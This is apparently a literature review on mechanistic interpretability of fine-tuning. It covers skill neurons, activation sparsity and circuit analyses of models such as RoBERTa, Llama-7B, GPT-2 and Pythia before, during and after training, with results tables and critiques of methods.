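| Task | Random guess | Whole model, tuned prompt | Best neurons, tuned prompt | Best neurons, random prompt | Best neurons, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 50.0 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 52.8 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 50.0 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 58.0 |
| Tweet (sentiment, 3 labels) | 33.3 | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
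| MNLI (text pairs, 3 labels) | 33.3 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 39.8 | 32.2 |
| QNLI (text pairs) | 50.0 | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 54.3 |
| AG News (topic) | 50.0 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 62.7 |
| DBpedia (topic) | 50.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 60.9 |

On all five two-label tasks, a single neuron did about as well as the whole model. The large number of candidates searched doesn't explain this result. RoBERTa-base has 36,864 MLP neurons, which over 127 prompt positions gives about 4.7 million combinations, but the best of that many random guessers would score only about 52% on SST-2's 13,470 validation sentences.

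### Disturbing the skill neurons

A neuron's activation can predict the label even if the model doesn't use that neuron, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model relies on the skill neurons. They added random noise to the activations of more and more neurons, either starting with the most predictive or in random order. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much faster when they started with the skill neurons. They plot the drops but don't give a summary number for their size.

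Related tasks had similar skill neurons. Rankings of neurons by predictivity correlated more strongly between tasks of the same type than between tasks of different types, and the rankings became more task-specific towards the top of the network. Disturbing the neurons most predictive for SST-2 or IMDB also hurt performance on Tweet more than disturbing the neurons most predictive for unrelated tasks. The choice of label words had little effect on the rankings. When Wang and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with random words, the rankings from different words had an average correlation of 0.87.

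They also tried keeping only the skill neurons. In the top nine layers, they left the 2% most predictive neurons working, fixed the other 98% at their baseline activations, and tuned a prompt for this reduced model. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.3% on SST-2 and from 76.8% to 70.0% on MNLI. These are small losses, but they didn't compare them with the losses from keeping a random 2%. The attention heads and the bottom three layers were also intact, so it's unclear how much of the remaining accuracy came from the skill neurons.

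### Whether pretraining created them

Wang and colleagues argue that skill neurons arise in pretraining. The weights were frozen, so prompt tuning can't have created new neurons. But the tuned prompt contains nearly 100,000 trained numbers, which might cause some neurons to carry information about the label that they otherwise wouldn't. We can test this with the random-prompt column in the table, because those prompts weren't trained.

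With random prompts, the best neurons still reached 96.0% accuracy on AG News and 78.1% on SST-2, far above the best neurons in an untrained model. They reached only 39.8% on MNLI, and on Tweet they did no better than those in the untrained model. The untrained model's Tweet score was identical in all five trials, so it is probably what a classifier gets by always choosing the most common label. The evidence that pretraining produced these neurons is therefore good for topics and simple sentiment but weak for MNLI and Tweet, which each have three labels.

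The second argument uses two other training methods that leave the neurons' input weights and value vectors fixed. Adapter tuning trains small new layers inserted into the network, while BitFit trains only the bias terms, which are constants that each layer adds to its results. Disturbing the skill neurons found through prompt tuning also damaged models trained with these methods more than disturbing random neurons did. All three methods therefore produced models that rely on some of the same neurons, which would be unlikely if the prompt had created them.

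Evidence from pretraining supports the same conclusion. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) followed OLMo and LLM-jp models during pretraining and measured how informative individual neurons were about the answers to tasks such as MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. The neurons gradually became more informative. The patterns for MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, were very similar, while those for a third test, CSQA, correlated with none of the others.

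### What frozen weights leave open

These experiments freeze the weights, so the weight change $D_i$ is zero for every neuron. They show that task-relevant neurons exist before fine-tuning, but not whether full fine-tuning would change them.

In theory, a neuron's predictivity should track its gradient better than its average activation does. If the errors on positive and negative reviews are $e$ and $-e$, they cancel in the value-vector gradient of a neuron that is equally active on both. They don't cancel for a neuron that separates the two. With an activation of 1.5 on positive reviews and 0.5 on negative ones, its gradient is $1.5e-0.5e=e$. The steady direction of such a gradient would matter under Adam too.

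But a neuron that already separates the labels may need little change. Training could reduce the error by altering a later layer to make better use of the neuron's output, before the neuron's own weights had moved far. Wang and colleagues' results fit either possibility. *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2024) went on to train only the task-specific neurons in Llama-2-7B and Bloom-7B, but restricting training to chosen neurons doesn't show which ones ordinary training would have changed.

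### Replications in other models

Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated the search in RoBERTa-base and extended it to the encoder of T5-base, the part of the model that reads the input. Both models had a few highly predictive neurons per dataset, mostly in the upper layers, and neuron rankings were similar for tasks of the same type.

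They also tested inputs altered to mislead a model without changing the meaning. On one paraphrase-detection task, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 37.2%, and T5's from 88.7% to 59.2%. T5's skill neurons remained among the most predictive on the altered inputs, but RoBERTa's did not. A list of task-relevant neurons can thus depend on the examples as well as the task, which would be a problem for anyone who measured activation on one sample and then fine-tuned on a rather different one.

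The evidence is thinner for decoders, which generate text from left to right and make up most current language models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, applied a more general version of the method to a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model. They placed the soft prompt after the input so that it could draw on the whole text, and measured how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with a chosen quantity, such as the type of question or the model's loss. On a test of sentence reasoning, only a handful of neurons had a correlation above 0.43. On arithmetic, one neuron's activation was unusually low on multiplication problems where the last digit was enough to pick the right answer from the choices. The method revealed this shortcut even though Zhao and colleagues hadn't labelled these problems in advance. They left causal tests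 to future work, so the study replicates the correlations but not the finding that disturbing the neurons harms performance.

### Sparse activation before and after fine-tuning

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared neuron activity before and after full fine-tuning in *MoEfication*, one of the few papers to do so. They split the MLPs of T5 models into groups of neurons that tend to fire together, so that the model can skip most groups on any one input. T5 uses ReLU, which makes active neurons easy to count.

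On average, an input activated 1.5% to 4.2% of the neurons in the base models, depending on model size, and 1.8% to 5.6% in the fine-tuned models. The share rose after fine-tuning in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that several neurons may start to learn the same task-specific pattern, but they describe the overall change as small.

These figures measure how many neurons fire, not which ones. If a base model activated 30 neurons out of 1,000 and the tuned model activated 30 different ones, both would show 3%. Zhang and colleagues also measured the base models on pretraining text and the tuned models on task data, so differences between the texts could hide or exaggerate the effect of training. And they fine-tuned with a learning rate of only $10^{-6}$, which limited how much the weights could change. A better test would run both models on the same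 task data and compare which neurons fire.

Sparse activation persists in newer models. *BitSparse* (2026) found that 92.7% of MLP activations were exactly zero in an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron base model, which uses a squared version of ReLU. Gated models have almost no exact zeros, so Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, instead set the smallest activations to zero and looked for the point where a model lost more than 1% of its performance. Pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning models all tolerated many zeros, and larger models generally tolerated more. This again compares amounts of activity, so it doesn't show whether tuning kept the same neurons active.

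### Which measure of activation finds the neurons that matter

Wang and colleagues found hardly any highly predictive neurons when they took each neuron's average or maximum activation over the words of the input, instead of its activation on the tuned prompt. Base activation is even cruder, because it also averages over examples and so discards any link with the label. They also tried an older "selectivity index", which compares a neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most with its average on the others. Neurons with a high index were no more important than random ones.

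Which neurons are most active depends on the task. *SelectInfer* (2026) listed the 40% most active neurons for different batches of prompts. The lists overlapped by 58.6% to 69.5% when the batches came from the same task, and by 24% to 26% when they came from different tasks. If these are Jaccard figures, random lists would overlap by 25%, so the lists for different tasks match no better than chance. That would be hard to reconcile with the paper's other finding, that some neurons are active on every task. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) also found neurons common to many tasks in Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 models. With those excluded, the remaining neurons for each task mainly affected that task.

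*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. The paper is about choosing training text that activates the same neurons as a target task. It switched off small groups of neurons in Qwen3-1.7B-Base and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks. One group had the highest average "impact". Another had the largest difference in average impact between 10,000 random inputs and 10,000 examples from HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a short passage continues.

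| Neurons switched off | Average accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | |
| 28 at random | 60.5% | −0.1 |
| 28 with the highest average impact | 60.3% | −0.3 |
| 28 with the largest contrast | 42.8% | −17.8 |
| 20 per layer at random | 60.4% | −0.2 |
| 20 per layer with high impact | 37.1% | −23.5 |

The small groups had 28 neurons according to the paper's text (one per layer in the random groups), but 25 according to the heading of its results table. Whichever is correct, selecting by contrast found a tiny group that the model depends on heavily, while selecting by average impact did not.

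The impact score, $|x\cdot u_i|$, is the size of only one of the two factors in a gated neuron's activation, so this result doesn't quite show that average activation is uninformative. If the other factor, $g(x\cdot k_i)$, is near zero, a neuron can have a high impact score and contribute almost nothing, so switching it off would do no harm. Ranking neurons by the product of both factors might have given a different result.

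Selecting neurons by average impact also worked better for larger groups. Switching off the 20 high-impact neurons in each layer did more damage than switching off the 28 contrast neurons, but it also removed 20 times as many neurons. When neurons were ranked by impact and switched off in groups of 50 per layer, the top group changed the loss 159 times as much as groups in the middle of the ranking.

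The contrast neurons were not specific to HellaSwag, either. Switching them off cut accuracy from 66.9% to 52.9% on HellaSwag and from 36.3% to 2.0% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The proportional drop was far larger on TriviaQA, even after subtracting the 25% that guessing would earn on HellaSwag. Comparing target text with random text apparently found neurons that the model needs for many tasks. The experiments did not include fine-tuning Qwen3 on HellaSwag, so they don't show whether the weights of those 28 neurons would change more than those of other neurons.

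## Circuits compared before and after fine-tuning

The skill-neuron experiments kept the weights frozen, so they couldn't show what happens to a task's components when training changes the weights. Researchers can test this by comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning. A circuit is a small set of components that reproduces most of a model's performance on a task by itself. If the base model's circuit still works in the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning has probably kept the base model's way of doing the task. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. They concluded that fine-tuning improves a mechanism the base model already has, but they also found much larger circuits in two of the fine-tuned models.

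### The seven-box task

Each prompt lists seven objects, each in a box labeled with a random letter, as in "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q". It ends with a phrase such as "Box F contains the", which the model should continue with "apple". Guessing at random among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The list names each object before its box, but the final phrase names the box first, so the model can't answer by finding the same phrase earlier in the prompt and copying the next word. Researchers call the ability to do this task entity tracking, although nothing moves between boxes in this version.

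The three fine-tuned models were Vicuna-7B, trained on user-shared conversations; Goat-7B, trained on arithmetic with LoRA; and FLoat-7B, trained on the same arithmetic without LoRA. Llama and Vicuna answered about two-thirds of the prompts correctly. Goat and FLoat answered 82% correctly, although they were fine-tuned on arithmetic rather than on prompts about boxes.

### How path patching found the circuit

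Path patching is a narrower form of activation patching. Ordinary patching of a head changes what every later component receives from it. Path patching changes only what one chosen receiver gets, such as another head or the final logits, and so measures the head's direct effect on that receiver. Prakash and colleagues paired each of 300 prompts with a noise prompt that had random objects, labels and question, and patched activations from the noise run into the original run. They scored each path by

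$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}}-p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct object with and without the patch. If patching a path lowers this probability from 0.6 to 0.3, the path scores −0.5. The most negative paths matter most.

The team searched backwards from the model's answer. They first found the attention heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that feed those, and so on, until they had four groups. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff, so the team chose the group sizes, for a total of 90 heads. They then dropped heads that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72. They searched only attention heads and kept every MLP in place.

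Each of the circuit's 72 components is an attention head at a particular token position. A few heads appear at more than one position, so the circuit contains 67 different heads out of Llama-7B's 1,024.

### What the four groups do

In the order in which information moves through the model, the groups are:

1. Five Structure Reader heads work at the box's label in the list, the "F" that follows "apple". They mostly attend to words in their own segment, "The apple is in box F".
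2. Twenty Position Detector heads work at the label in the question. They pick up where in the list the matching box appeared, for example first.
3. Seven Position Transmitter heads bring this position to the last token of the prompt.
4. Forty Value Fetcher heads, also at the last token, use the position to attend to the right object and raise the logit of "apple".

To establish these roles, Prakash and colleagues trained masks to find sets of heads that change the answer in a predicted way when their outputs are patched together. For example, one prompt lists a document, a pot and a cross and asks about the first box, while another lists a book, a cup and a computer and asks about the third. If a set of heads carries the object, patching their outputs from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer "computer". If they carry the position, the model should answer "cross",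 the third object in the first prompt.

All 40 Value Fetchers carried the object, while 5 of the 7 Position Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Position Detectors carried its position. The tests did not show what the Structure Readers carry, so they are named only for where they attend. In further tests, adding irrelevant text to the prompt had little effect on the positional information, but adding another object and box at the start had a larger effect. The model may therefore be numbering the pairs from the beginning of the list.

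### The base circuit in the fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model, replaced the output of every other head with its average, and measured accuracy on 500 prompts. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Base circuit only | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
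| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits with the same number of heads at each position got at most 1% right, so these 72 heads matter in all four models. The full Goat model is 16 percentage points more accurate than Llama, but the 72 heads on their own improved by only 7 points, so the rest of the gain depends on other heads.

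### The larger circuits in Goat and FLoat

When Prakash and colleagues repeated the whole search in Goat and FLoat, they found circuits of 175 heads each, compared with 72 in the original circuit. These are counts after pruning; before it, the Goat and FLoat circuits had 200 heads each and the original had 90.

Some of the difference in size may still come from the team's choice of starting sizes for the two searches rather than from fine-tuning. Pruning only removes heads, so a search in Goat that started from 90 could not have ended with 175. Starting from 200 heads in Llama as well would have made the two counts easier to compare.

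The paper describes the larger circuits as roughly supersets of the base circuit. By its counts, 54 of the 72 base heads (75%) keep their role in each of Goat's and FLoat's circuits, whereas random groups of the same sizes would share about 4. The mismatch may be smaller than these counts suggest. Thirteen of the 40 Value Fetchers are missing from Goat's Value Fetcher group, but five of them are in its Position Transmitter group, which works at the same token. Most of the heads with the largest effects in Llama remained among the most influential in Goat, which agrees with what Pandere and colleagues found for instruction tuning.

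It is less clear that the additional heads learned the task during fine-tuning. If they had, they should be useless in the base model, which we can check because the paper ran every circuit in every model:

| Model | 72-head Llama circuit | 175-head Goat circuit | 175-head FLoat circuit | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
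| Goat-7B | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Llama did better with only Goat's heads switched on than with its own circuit or with all its heads. Prakash and colleagues suspect that Llama has other heads that work against the right answer, and that running only the Goat circuit switches these off, which would explain why the circuit beats the full model. The gain over Llama's own circuit suggests that some of the heads Goat uses could already help with the task before fine-tuning. However, FLoat's circuit raised Llama's score by only 3 points, which could easily be chance with 500 prompts. Fine-tuning may have drawn on heads already suited to the task, given new roles to others, or both.

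Even the 175-head circuits leave out heads that can do the task. The full FLoat model still answered 51% of the prompts correctly after the team removed all 68 Value Fetchers. Some of the remaining heads may be backups.

### Cross-model activation patching

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find out which step had improved. This method runs the same prompt through two models and copies activations from one into the same components of the other. They copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from Goat or FLoat into Llama.

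Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs from the fine-tuned model into Llama raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, and copying the Position Transmitters' outputs also helped substantially. The paper concludes that the fine-tuned models carry better positional information and use it to retrieve a better representation of the object. The patch could have failed, because fine-tuning might have changed how the heads encode information so much that Llama couldn't use their outputs.

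The experiment shows where the improvement appears, but the weights may have changed at a different step. The Value Fetchers come last, so an improvement at any earlier step would also show up in their outputs. The gain from the Position Transmitters suggests that part of the improvement arises earlier.

### Arithmetic training and box prompts

Prakash and colleagues didn't measure weight changes, so their study doesn't test whether activation in the base model predicts them. Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on arithmetic, but the team found the circuit using prompts about boxes and didn't record which heads arithmetic activates in Llama. A head could be vital for the box task and almost inactive on arithmetic.

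If arithmetic training improves box tracking through components that both tasks use, a search limited to attention heads could also miss them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for several tasks, including addition, and found that the components they share are overwhelmingly MLP blocks. Attention heads appeared mainly in the task-specific parts.

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) retested Llama-7B and FLoat on the original form of the task, which lists each box before its contents and then describes objects being added, removed or moved. On boxes whose contents hadn't changed, FLoat scored 89.3% and Llama 97.9%. On boxes whose contents had changed at least once, FLoat scored 5.9% and Llama 4.3%, and neither beat a random baseline. The paper also found no consistent benefit from mathematical training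 in other model families. Goat and FLoat may therefore have improved at something more specific than entity tracking, such as looking up an object when the question reverses the word order.

### Circuits for mathematical reasoning

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared circuits on a task closer to the training data. It studied Qwen models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, and built circuits from competition mathematics problems. About two-thirds of the attention heads in the base circuit remained after this training, and many new heads appeared. All the MLPs remained too, but each counted as a single component, so the comparison did not measure changes in the neurons inside them.

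The two circuits were found using different text, which makes their overlap harder to interpret. For the base model, Park and colleagues used answers in its own style as the normal input and answers in the reasoning model's style as the corrupted input. For the reasoning model, they swapped the two. Some heads may appear in only one circuit because the text changed, rather than because the weights did.

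Tests of the new heads gave mixed results. Switching off between five and ten of them in the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Switching off new heads in the 7-billion-parameter model raised its score from 40.0% to 53.3%. New heads in a circuit are therefore not necessarily the reason a model improves. The paper also tracked circuits throughout training, which gives more detail than comparing only the start and the end.

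### Small models with a known mechanism

Researchers have to infer a large language model's original mechanism before they can study what fine-tuning did to it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made this easier in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* by using small models whose abilities they had chosen.

Some of these models came from Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. One model counted how often the letter "a" appears in a string, and its attention maps showed tokens attending to the a's. The team then fine-tuned this model to count b's.

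The other models learned their abilities from data. They had about 3 million parameters and were trained on strings from an artificial grammar. Each string began with tokens that specified a task and a letter, such as counting a's. Pretraining covered five kinds of counting and indexing, and the main experiment then fine-tuned the models only to count b's.

Jain and colleagues also built a shortcut into some of the fine-tuning data. In the grammar experiments, strings with the shortcut had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one. When every fine-tuning string allowed the shortcut and b had been rare in pretraining, the model reached 100% accuracy on strings with the shortcut and 0% on strings without it. The model had apparently kept its old ability and learned a small adjustment on top of it, which they call a wrapper.

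### Removing the wrapper

After this fine-tuning, the models did badly when asked to count a's. To test whether the old ability was still there, Jain and colleagues looked for weights whose removal would bring it back. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss on the original task by roughly $-w\,g$, where $g$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to $w$. Removing the weights with the largest $w\,g$ should therefore reduce the loss most.

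In the grammar models, removing 5 to 15 neurons (here, rows of a weight matrix) restored the ability to count a's and damaged the new ability to count b's. In the Tracr model, removing a single weight could raise accuracy on counting a's by more than 60 percentage points, but only after fine-tuning on data with the shortcut. The pruned model still gave a range of counts, so it wasn't just repeating one common answer.

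The team got similar results with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a quantity from a model's activations. In most cases, a probe could still recover the number of a's after fine-tuning, so the model was still computing the count even when it no longer gave it as the answer.

These experiments show that removing a few weights can undo the new behaviour, but not that fine-tuning changed only a few weights. The grammar models were trained with AdamW, which tends to move nearly every weight that receives a gradient, and the study didn't measure how far each weight moved. Panigrahi and colleagues found with RoBERTa that the weights that produce a new skill can differ from the ones that change most.

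A second Tracr program shows more clearly which component changed. Its first block sorted a list, and its third read off the fifth-largest item. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to return an item of a different rank. At the lowest learning rate, accuracy on the new task reached 91%, and the attention maps showed that the sorting stayed intact while the reading changed. Both blocks process every list, so we couldn't have predicted from their activity which one would change. Training altered the part that produced the wrong answer, as we would expect from the error factor in the gradient.

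### Learning rate and relevance

Fine-tuning didn't always preserve the original mechanism. In the sorting model, raising the learning rate tenfold or a hundredfold distorted the sorting and left accuracy on the new task at 29% and 53%, respectively. A thousandfold increase brought accuracy to 99%, presumably because the model had learned another way to do the task. In the counting model, the highest learning rate damaged the compiled mechanism so badly that further training on the original task didn't restore it.

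In the grammar models, the outcome also depended on how relevant the pretrained abilities were to the new task. Jain and colleagues varied this by changing how often pretraining included counting b's. Before fine-tuning, both models counted a's almost perfectly. The model that had rarely counted b's in pretraining counted them correctly 27% of the time, and the other nearly always did. The table gives accuracy in percent after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on data without the shortcut.

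| Share of b in pretraining counting tasks | Fine-tuning learning rate | Counting a's | Counting b's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10^{-4}$ | 9.5 | 100 |
| 0.1% | $10^{-5}$ | 10.2 | 99.8 |
| 0.1% | $10^{-6}$ | 29.0 | 51.8 |
| 30% | $10^{-4}$ | 14.7 | 100 |
| 30% | $10^{-5}$ | 97.5 | 100 |
| 30% | $10^{-6}$ | 99.9 | 99.8 |

The model that could already count b's had little to learn, and at the two lower learning rates it could still count a's after fine-tuning. This fits the gradient argument that well-predicted data produce small updates. But at the highest learning rate, it lost most of its accuracy on a's. The model that had rarely seen b had to change more, and it couldn't learn to count b's properly without losing the ability to count a's.

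Prior ability didn't fully protect a model from the shortcut when every fine-tuning string allowed it. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the model with 30% practice still counted b's correctly on 90% of ordinary strings after 1,000 steps, but further training moved it away from this working method, and its accuracy fell to 20% after 10,000 steps.

### How quickly the old ability returns

To test whether the old ability had survived, Jain and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned models on the original task again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. If the ability were gone, relearning it should take about as long as learning it the first time. Models with substantial practice counting b's recovered the ability to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with little practice took about 3,000. A control model that had first learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count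 a's, and succeeded only at the higher of the two learning rates.

The ability was hard to remove even on purpose. After models were fine-tuned to give wrong answers to questions about a, reverse fine-tuning still restored the right answers about as quickly as before. In another experiment, a model learned several task tokens that all meant "count", but only one was used in fine-tuning. If pretraining had included enough examples with b, the model failed to count a's when given the fine-tuned token but counted them perfectly when given another, so fine-tuning had changed when the model used the ability more than it had changed the ability itself.

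Quick relearning is good evidence that a model has kept useful structure, but it doesn't show that the weights behind the ability didn't change. Many weights could each have changed a little and still left the model close to a solution for the old task.

The team repeated the test on 91-million-parameter models that write children's stories. They used three methods to fine-tune the models to stop writing stories with a plot twist, then trained them on such stories again. With one method, the share of generated stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% in 30 steps. A control model that had seen no twists in pretraining rose from 12% to 31%. Nearly all the reported shares are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests each comes from only about 16 stories, so the differences between individual figures mean little. The models' loss on stories with twists is better evidence. It fell within 30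 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

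## Circuits followed step by step during fine-tuning

Comparing a circuit only before and after fine-tuning can't show whether its heads gradually became stronger or whether the model lost an ability and then rebuilt it. Several teams have therefore searched for the circuit again at successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Some conclude that fine-tuning amplifies the existing circuit, and others conclude that the circuit moves to different components. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measure change.

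### Amplification in GPT-2

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task whose circuit earlier researchers had worked out by hand. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" and should continue with "Rebecca", the name that has appeared only once.

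The circuit uses a small fraction of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "Mark" appears twice, and S-inhibition heads use this to make later heads attend less to "Mark". Name mover heads then attend to "Rebecca" and raise its logit, while negative name movers lower it. Backup name movers take over if a researcher ablates the name movers.

The team trained on 6,360 sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data). They measured performance by the logit difference, the right name's logit minus the repeated name's. It was 3.55 in the base model, so the right name was already roughly 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The last column below gives the difference between the new and original circuits' scores, with both circuits run in the same fine-tuned model.

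| Epochs | Full model | New circuit | Added by new components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

The original components accounted for about 81% of the new circuit's score after one epoch and 98% after 100 epochs. The circuit grew from 1.92% to 2.68% of the model, but the added components contributed less and less.

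Chhabra and colleagues call this circuit amplification and identify three sources. First, more heads began to do the same jobs. Second, the existing heads did their jobs more strongly. For example, the name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) attended less to the repeated name and wrote the right name more strongly to the residual stream. The third source was a change of role. L10H10 had been a backup head, but after three epochs it behaved like an ordinary name mover, and its direct contribution to the logit difference had risen from 0.4 to 1.8.

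The negative name movers also became stronger, even in the longer runs, although they lower the correct name's logit. Earlier work cited in the paper describes them as copy suppressors, heads that lower the logit of a word that earlier layers already favour. If the name movers in layer 9 wrote more strongly, a copy suppressor in layer 11 would too, even if its own weights stayed the same. The team didn't measure weight changes, so this explanation is untested.

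Fine-tuning on other data had smaller effects. The logit difference was 5.39 in a GPT-2 model tuned on instructions, 4.5 in one tuned on mathematics papers and 3.46 in one tuned on Wikipedia text. The Wikipedia figure is slightly below the base model's, so further training doesn't always cause amplification.

### Corrupted data and retraining

Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on wrong answers. In one dataset, the repeated name replaced the right one, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". Over five epochs, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now copied the repeated name, and the negative name movers suppressed that name instead of the right one. Ablating the S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect.

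A second dataset replaced the answer with a random name. After three epochs, the model gave many names nearly equal logits. For example, on a prompt where the answer was "Mary", the logits were 21.70 for "Mary" and 21.40 for "Elizabeth". The S-inhibition heads now steered the name movers away from both names in the sentence, and the name movers stopped copying. Fine-tuning on a third dataset, which kept the right answer but replaced the second "Mark" with a new name, had no noticeable effect on the circuit.

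The paper concludes that corruption is localized to the circuit. To check this, the team copied each head's attention pattern from a corrupted model into the original, and the largest effects were mostly at heads in the circuit. Exceptions included L8H11, which began to copy the repeated name. The experiment is still good evidence that training on wrong answers mainly changes what the task's existing heads do.

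When the team retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences, the original mechanism returned, stronger than it had been in the base model. They call this neuroplasticity. It resembles the quick relearning that Jain and colleagues found, but the team had no control model that had never had the circuit, so we can't tell how much the recovery depended on what remained of the circuit.

A second task gave similar results but involved MLPs more. GPT-2 had to give a later year to complete a sentence about a war that began in, say, 1717. Three epochs of fine-tuning roughly doubled the strength with which head L9H1 wrote the starting year, from 17.31 to 36.72, and the MLP in layer 9 separated later from earlier years more sharply. Training the model to give earlier years instead removed most attention heads from the circuit and switched the MLPs from favouring later years to favouring earlier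 ones. Retraining on correct sentences reversed both changes.

### Activity across all the heads

The GPT-2 study followed a few heads with known roles. In the earlier *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns* (2024), Zhao, Du and colleagues scored every attention head in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and OPT-6.7B before, during and after fine-tuning on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks. They defined a head's "activation level" as its attention weights multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights. This is closer to a measure of causal importance than of base activation.

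The scores became more even after fine-tuning. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all heads score the same and close to 1 when one head has the whole total, fell from 0.50 to 0.33 in Llama, from 0.48 to 0.38 in Gemma and from 0.42 to 0.38 in OPT. If training had strengthened every head in proportion to its starting score, the coefficient would not have changed. The heads that dominated the base models therefore ended up with a smaller share of the total, although a few heads still scored far above the rest. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a later paper on post-training, cites a similar finding that activations were stronger and less concentrated in a few connections after RL.

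Zhao and colleagues also found that the patterns became more specific to each task, with lower correlations between tasks after fine-tuning than before. For a task of solving mathematics problems in code, a weighted sum of the changes from a mathematics task and a coding task explained 97% of the variance in the change across heads.

Most of the shift came in the first training steps, which the paper takes as evidence that changing a few parameters can greatly alter activation patterns. But the team fine-tuned all the parameters and didn't report how many changed. Their result shows that a few small updates can greatly alter the patterns, and those updates could have been spread across the whole model.

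### Nodes and edges

The base GPT-2 model almost always chose the right name, so fine-tuning had little to correct. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) wanted tasks that the base model did badly, so in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* they used five kinds of mathematics problem: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and evaluating linear functions. Their main model, Pythia-1.4B, got 18.8% of the least common multiples right before training and 92.8% after fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 32. They repeated some of the tests on GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

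They found circuits with EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that scores edges. An edge is the connection through which one node, such as an attention head or an MLP, affects another. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the normal and corrupted activations. The team kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores and repeated this at up to ten checkpoints during training. They then divided the average number of changes between checkpoints by the size of the initial circuit:

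$$\text{change rate}=\frac{c_1+c_2+\cdots+c_n}{n\,N_0}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of nodes (or edges) that enter or leave the circuit in the interval $t$ between two checkpoints, $n$ is the number of intervals, and $N_0$ is the number of nodes (or edges) in the initial circuit.

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes on the three tasks the paper highlights. Edges also changed more than nodes in the other two models, under two alternatives to LoRA, and in full fine-tuning. Changes became smaller as training went on. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, while edges changed mostly in the middle layers. The paper uses these edge changes to decide where to give LoRA more capacity.

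Wang and colleagues contrast this reorganization with the GPT-2 and entity-tracking studies, in which circuits mostly gained components. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because a node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so edges can change more easily than nodes. For example, a head that loses nine of its ten edges still counts as one node.

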